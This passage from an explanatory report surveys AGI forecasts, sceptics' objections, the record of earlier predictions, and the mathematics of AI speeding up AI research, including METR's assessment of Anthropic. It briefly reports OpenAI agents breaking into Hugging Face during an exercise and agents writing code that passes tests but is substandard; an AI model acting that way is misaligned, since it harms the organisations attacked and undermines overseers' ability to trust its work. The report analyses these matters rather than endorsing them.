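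If METR is right that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow in parallel, accepting Marcus's objection means moving the forecast dates later by a fixed amount, without changing the growth rate. OpenAI's figures are evidence against parallel growth, because its 50% horizon seems to have grown much faster than its 80% horizon. More data on short tasks would help settle the question, since models should become reliable on those first.

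The horizon estimates are also imprecise. On its original tasks, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This imprecision is a serious problem for comparing two models but matters much less for forecasting. A twofold error in either direction, which METR describes as normal for earlier models, shifts a forecast by the time the horizon takes to double.

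An agent needs to be more reliable when its work is harder to check. Suppose a person takes ten hours to do a task and one hour to check an agent's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends six hours per task on average, a saving of 40%. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to 11 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. A tax official can quickly check whether a letter quotes the right rule, but to find out whether an audit missed hidden income, she might have to redo most of the audit. In that case, even an 80% success rate would save her little or no time.

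METR has similarly found that AI agents perform substantially worse on software tasks when it judges their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests on it. Agents often produce code that passes the tests but that a careful colleague would send back.

Marcus has kept his view. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he denied that the episode showed technology beyond human control. A person at OpenAI had launched the exercise, he wrote, and ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. But that argument concerns control rather than reliability. A system can be dangerously capable for an hour and still be too unreliable to run an office for a year, so the break-in is weak evidence about reliability either way.

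### Today's methods may lack something essential

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in talks since 2023 LeCun has argued that this makes errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would stay on course. He favours systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

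The formula assumes that a model can't detect and correct its mistakes. Current models often do, especially when a program flags an error. The long computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 could not have passed if errors had accumulated uncorrected. LeCun's argument is stronger where nothing checks the intermediate steps, as when an official forms a view of a business over months of interviews.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower criticism. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said AGI was about a decade away because models still lacked several abilities, including continual learning, the ability to retain what one learns on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each assignment with only its training and whatever notes it receives. A tax official who has worked in one town for ten years knows which trades hide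 cash and which accountants cut corners, and much of that is never written down. Naam made the same criticism in September 2026. The lack of continual learning may also explain part of the gap he found, since the specialist who works ten times faster than a newcomer does so partly because of what she remembers.

Karpathy's tone changed within two months. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that in December 2025, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy posted about a profession in upheaval, with programmers writing less and less of the code themselves. He gave no new date for AGI. He may have concluded only that agents could transform programming without the missing abilities, which would fit his earlier forecast for everything else.

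In 2024 he also coined the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, often unpredictably. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* gives the example of chatbots that advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needed to take his car there. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that 42 of 53 models recommended walking in a similar question about a car wash. The article also shows that exam results can predict research ability poorly. The best model scored 93% on graduate-level science questions, above the experts' 81.2%, but the best systems scored below 20% on replicating astrophysics papers.

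These scores are poor evidence of what AI still can't do, because they predate the models of autumn 2026 and developers tend to fix any failure that becomes famous. The unpredictability matters more. A tax office can plan around a known weakness, but planning is much harder when a system handles a thousand difficult returns correctly and then misreads an easy one, because nobody knows which return to check.

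Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that the methods work but objects to how much computing power they need. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he pointed out how slowly error falls as computing power grows. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error would therefore take about a million times (2²⁰) as much computing power. In 2026 Ord still expected a slowdown, and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power.

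Small reductions in prediction error have brought large gains in what models can do, so the power law alone doesn't show that progress will stop. Spending is a better guide to whether Ord is right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which neither company can sustain for long. But Epoch AI also estimates there that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better efficiency accounts for the difference, a factor of about 1.8, and could partly offset a slowdown in spending.

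OpenAI's internal costs could support either side. In October its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Much of the longer-run increase comes from heavier use, since agents were working 11 times as long per researcher as in May. In October they worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, which implies a cost of about $420 per eight-hour day. The cost and usage figures may not describe the same typical researcher, but if they are even roughly comparable, an agent's day costs much less than an OpenAI engineer's.

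### Institutions change more slowly than models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument from diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough can speed up progress in methods without much affecting adoption.

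The sceptics' main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building, the production line and the workers' jobs around electric power. It took about 40 years for the benefits to show clearly in productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that the health-software company Epic sold to American hospitals. The tool used antibiotic prescriptions as one of its signals, so some of its predictions came after a doctor had already suspected infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. After failures like this, sensible hospitals test the next tool for longer before relying on it.

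Adoption figures for 2026 give their argument some support. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by spring 2031. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

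Counting firms is a crude measure, because a shop that uses a chatbot for its advertisements counts the same as a bank that has automated a department. The straight-line projection is also crude, since adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The profit figure is better evidence, because firms that had replaced much of their intellectual work should see the effect in their accounts. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. Agents may have only recently become good enough at long tasks to matter, or, as Naam argues, they may still fail too often.

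A ministry is likely to move more slowly than a bank or a shop. Suppose a laboratory has a model in January 2030 that can do all of the tax official's desk work. The ministry must find money in its next budget and run a tender, which losing bidders may challenge. Its lawyers must decide whether a machine may read taxpayers' records, and whether an assessment is valid if no official has examined it. The legislature may have to change the law. Technicians must connect the model to databases that could be decades old. A cautious ministry would then run the model alongside its officials for a full tax year and see how the first appeals turn out. Even without opposition from staff or voters, this could easily take five years.

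AI at parity could do much of this work. It could draft the tender, convert the databases, research the legal questions and train the staff. It might also need less rebuilding than electricity did, because a system that reads email and uses ordinary office software can take over tasks without new buildings or forms. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. A ministry faces no such competition, but its finance department will notice how much banks are saving.

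Other delays would remain. AI can't bring forward the end of the tax year, and judges would still want to hear appeals before they trusted the new assessments. Politicians might wait for an election before taking the risk. If technical and clerical work made up three of the five years and AI cut that to six months, the ministry would still need two and a half years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with the forecasters. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. On that account, the history of electricity is a good guide to the next few years of adoption but a poor one to what would follow parity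 with humans. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether parity is near.

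## How far apart are the forecasts, and how well have earlier ones done?

Current forecasts for human-level AI run from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters who use a less demanding definition, or who assume that nobody deliberately slows development, tend to give earlier dates, but those choices explain only part of the spread. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how long recent trends will last and how much to trust what AI companies report about themselves. Since 2025 most forecasters have underestimated progress on tests of AI, some by years, but they correctly expected jobs and economic output to barely change. This is a good reason to move the later forecasts earlier, though there is little basis for deciding by how much.

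### The current dates

Some of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

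Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was still "comfortable" in September 2026 with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. After November's mathematics and physics results, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65%. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI would also achieve exceptional feats, such as devising new scientific theories.

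| Forecaster | Date of answers | Threshold | Condition | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Late 2026 | Minimal AGI | None reported | 65% by 2028 |
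| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, which his company defines as having the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | None reported | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AGI, no definition reported | None reported | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
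| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agrees that it exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agrees that it exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

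### Why the dates differ

Forecasters who give dates for two thresholds put them several years apart. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, and Metaculus's forecasters put the harder of their two thresholds about four years after the easier one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give dates some 20 years later than Legg and Hassabis, so differences in threshold probably account for less than half of that gap. Some forecasts specify no threshold. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how to score the prediction a year later.

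Several of these dates are conditional, which makes them look earlier than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds falls in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The AI Futures Project's condition has the same effect, so someone who shares its view of the technology but thinks that governments or companies might well slow development should expect a later date than 2027.

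AI Impacts published its survey in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the progress in time horizons. Their median date for machines that outdo people at every task has moved steadily closer, according to Portfolio: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The same people would very likely give an earlier date today. If the median had kept moving as fast as it did between the last two surveys, it would have reached about 2033 by the end of 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years. Careful forecasters should revise in both directions about equally often, because they should already have allowed for any change they can see coming. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been reacting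 too slowly.

A change of wording can move a date even further. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the researchers really expect people to have the first kind of machine and then wait generations for the second. Whatever the reason for the 69-year gap, the survey can't do much to settle whether 2027 or 2050 is the better guess.

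In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people in which year a milestone would reach a given probability, and others how probable the milestone would be by a given year. People tend to give later dates when the question fixes the year. Combining the two sets of answers, as AI Impacts did, is sensible, but it makes the headline date depend partly on the mix of the two forms.

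The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. In 2025 it described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of its panel would later choose each one as the closest to reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable option. The criticism is fair, but the dates in the table come from a different question, which had a written definition.

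Who answers a survey can also affect its forecasts. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. These researchers know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but their money and reputations also depend on fast progress. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

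Outsiders can also give early dates if the standard for AGI is low enough. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds put AGI at 2031 or earlier. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must expect that breakthrough soon.

Surveys differ on whether superforecasters, who have no obvious stake in AI, are more cautious about its progress. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public in which the superforecasters favoured slower progress. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts. Opinion also varies a great deal within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy,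 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so even someone who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of dates.

The AI Futures Project's dates depend more than the others on evidence from inside one company. Before November, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Both moved to 2027 mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, in an assessment whose most informative evidence Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues checked the new date by several methods:

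- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The results are close together, but the methods draw heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will err in the same direction.

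Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts much of the same evidence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people have overreacted to METR's findings, which mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

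### How earlier forecasts did

Mathematics produced the largest misses. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 thought AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the next round, in December 2024, the median answer was even later, at about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than two years after that survey.

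That comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because mathematicians have not yet accepted OpenAI's result in the way the prize requires, and a person directed Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a looser question, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and its median expert gave that only a 60% chance. If the Riemann proof stands, it meets that description 14 years before the deadline.

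Benjamin Todd scored several groups on the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He had himself argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had some interest in this result. But many of his comparisons use questions that the Forecasting Research Institute had put to its panel in advance, and he reports his own misses:

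| Measure | Earlier forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
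| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

On both tests, Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

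One model nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for the time horizon while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' longer forecast is odder, as they gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Together, the two answers imply that the horizon would double about every seven months during 2026 and then only about every three years. Some experts may have expected a shortage of computing power or a deliberate slowdown, or they may have had no clear picture of what would happen after 2026. At four months per doubling, the horizon would have reached eight hours in autumn 2026. METR has published no such figure, though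 Naam had already used Epoch's index to estimate a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's best model.

Company leaders do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had resolved five predictions, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site selects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to fail.

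The two scorings can both be right, because the site's scoring depends only on whether an event happened by its deadline, while Todd looks at how late it was. He suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. If the same proportional delay applied to Hassabis's forecast of two or three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But the rule is drawn from much shorter predictions, so applying it here is a big stretch, and it doesn't help interpret forecasts from someone like Musk, who predicted AGI for 2025 and then for 2026.

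*AI 2027* is a better test than most company predictions because it made dozens of specific claims. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace of progress for each measure, where 1 means as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, or 0.75 if each prediction is counted separately instead of grouped by type. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was much slower than predicted, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

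By July the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to about 0.75. Todd cites a later range of 0.7 to 0.9, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, though still too fast. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The group's forecasts since then have been much less steady. In February 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding was the early 2030s, and the group judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, they thought AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario, and Lifland expected AI to reach a harder milestone in 2027.

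In their last forecast, less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. METR's estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times, in which case AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times and the model's forecast would have been much closer.

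### What the record says about a date for parity

The misses are not fully independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to fall back towards the older trend. Todd says this assumption explains much of his own error, and that he had corrected it by the end of 2025. The same assumption can therefore account for misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Forecasters can correct it, so they need not keep making the same mistake until 2050.

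How much earlier the slow forecasts should be depends on which measure most resembles parity with humans. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AGI in 24 years, or about 2050. FrontierMath scores rose in about one year as much as Todd had expected them to rise in five. If AGI also came five times as fast as the experts expect, it would arrive in 2031. Revenue grew perhaps one and a half times as fast as expected, and the same speedup would put AGI in 2042. GDP and employment changed roughly as forecasters expected, so on that evidence the forecast could stay at 2050.

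Forecasts of parity are probably more accurate than those for mathematics tests but less accurate than those for employment, because forecasters have made their largest errors where a computer can mark the answers, and that covers only part of intellectual work. The correct forecasts about employment don't favour the slow view, because almost everyone on both sides expected little effect by 2026, including Todd, who thought that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

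Long-range forecasts of AGI are harder to judge because so few have reached their target dates. Legg's is one of the oldest still open. At the end of 2011 he published a forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, and he repeated it in 2023 on Patel's podcast, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The same 50% implies a higher chance per year as 2028 gets closer. Spread evenly over the 17 years from 2011 to the end of 2028, it comes to about 4% a year. In September 2026, with little more than two years left, it came to about 26% a year, and his reported 65% came to about 40%. If minimal AGI arrives on time, Legg will deserve a lot of credit, but one success at even odds would be weak evidence for his method and for his date for full AGI.

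Accuracy about 2025 also doesn't test the part of *AI 2027* that most affects its dates, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Small errors about that acceleration can shift those dates substantially. When Lifland and Kokotajlo projected the 0.65 pace forward, the scenario's climb from automated coding to superintelligence ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

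The 2027 forecasts will soon be easy to check. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about its central milestone. But if companies or governments deliberately slow development before then, the forecast will go untested, because the project assumed that they wouldn't.

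## Would AI keep improving quickly after it matched people?

AI would probably improve faster once it could do AI research as well as people, because a company could then run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Whether the pace would keep rising is much less certain, and depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it has to wait for computing power. In September 2026 a group of economists estimated that AI was speeding up AI research, but not by enough to keep progress accelerating. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even if AI did improve very quickly, the economy could grow far more slowly, because it would still rely on tasks that AI can't do or can't speed up.

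### How one improvement could speed up the next

The feedback loop depends mainly on software. When researchers find better ways to design and train models, a company needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, so software efficiency doubled about every nine months. If AI systems did the research, more efficient software would let a company run more of them on the same chips, and they would find further improvements.

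But the easy improvements tend to come first. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether the AI workforce could grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month rises in step with software efficiency. To double efficiency once more, the total effort to date must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The AI workforce now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

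| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months | 27 years |

Each doubling comes sooner than the last when r is above 1 and takes longer when r is below 1, though the loop still helps. At r = 0.7, from the third doubling on, software would improve more slowly than it has recently, unless the company also bought more chips.

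Taken literally, r = 1.2 gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That can't happen, because no program can do useful work with no computation. At some point r would have to fall. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, while most writers use it for any period of much faster progress. A few doublings at r = 1.2 would count in the looser sense.

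### What is r likely to be?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into one year. They also acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

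The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough check. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. AI companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If staff make up a third of research costs and chips the rest, effort has grown about threefold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth differ much more:

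| Growth in software efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1. They differ mostly because researchers disagree about how fast software has improved. The companies could settle this disagreement by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model. Outsiders have had only uncertain figures for that since 2024.

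### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to Eth and Davidson's argument is that these estimates of r count chips as part of the research effort, while their scenario holds the number of chips fixed. AI researchers need scarce computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

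This can make a large difference. If staff count for a third of research effort and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises total effort by only 26% (2^(1/3)). At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.4 times as long as the last, and five doublings would take 67 months instead of 24. Progress would slow faster than it does in the table at r = 0.7.

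Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, as it has in the past, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that need falls exactly in step with gains in efficiency, research effort doubles each time after all, and five doublings again take 24 months. This argument works for ideas that a company can test on small models, but less well for ideas that succeed on small models and fail on large ones, because the largest models have kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from one attempt to use differences in wages and chip prices to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing computing power.

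Eth and Davidson also consider the months that it takes to train a model from scratch. At r = 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months, so by then training time could set the pace unless companies found ways to shorten it or to improve models without starting again. They think such workarounds are possible. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, sees data as an obstacle as well as computing power, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.)

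Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns when they all work at once, since some duplicate each other's work and others wait for results. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that this could delay a runaway loop even after AI had automated research. In a simple version of the model, suppose that twice as many AI researchers do only 1.4 times as much work in a month, while r, measured against the size of the workforce, stays at 1.2. Each doubling would still be shorter than the last, but only by about 6% instead of 11%. The first five would take 27 months, only slightly longer than before, but the total time for all the doublings would approach about nine years instead of 55 months.

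### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and software efficiency, figures for staff and code, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It then used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models had improved before and after October 2025.

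| Comparison | Rate of improvement relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

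The second and third rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The third is a reason for caution, since METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

METR's result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would also be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. If METR is right, the models Anthropic releases in 2027 should show the faster trend.

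METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, AI alone has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. People were still in charge of the work, and staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

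Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. But the answers are consistent with a twofold speed-up. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them 12 times as productive makes research only about 2.3 times as fast (12^(1/3)).

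Code output provides similar evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption is doubtful, because there is little reason to keep code short when an AI system can write it easily.

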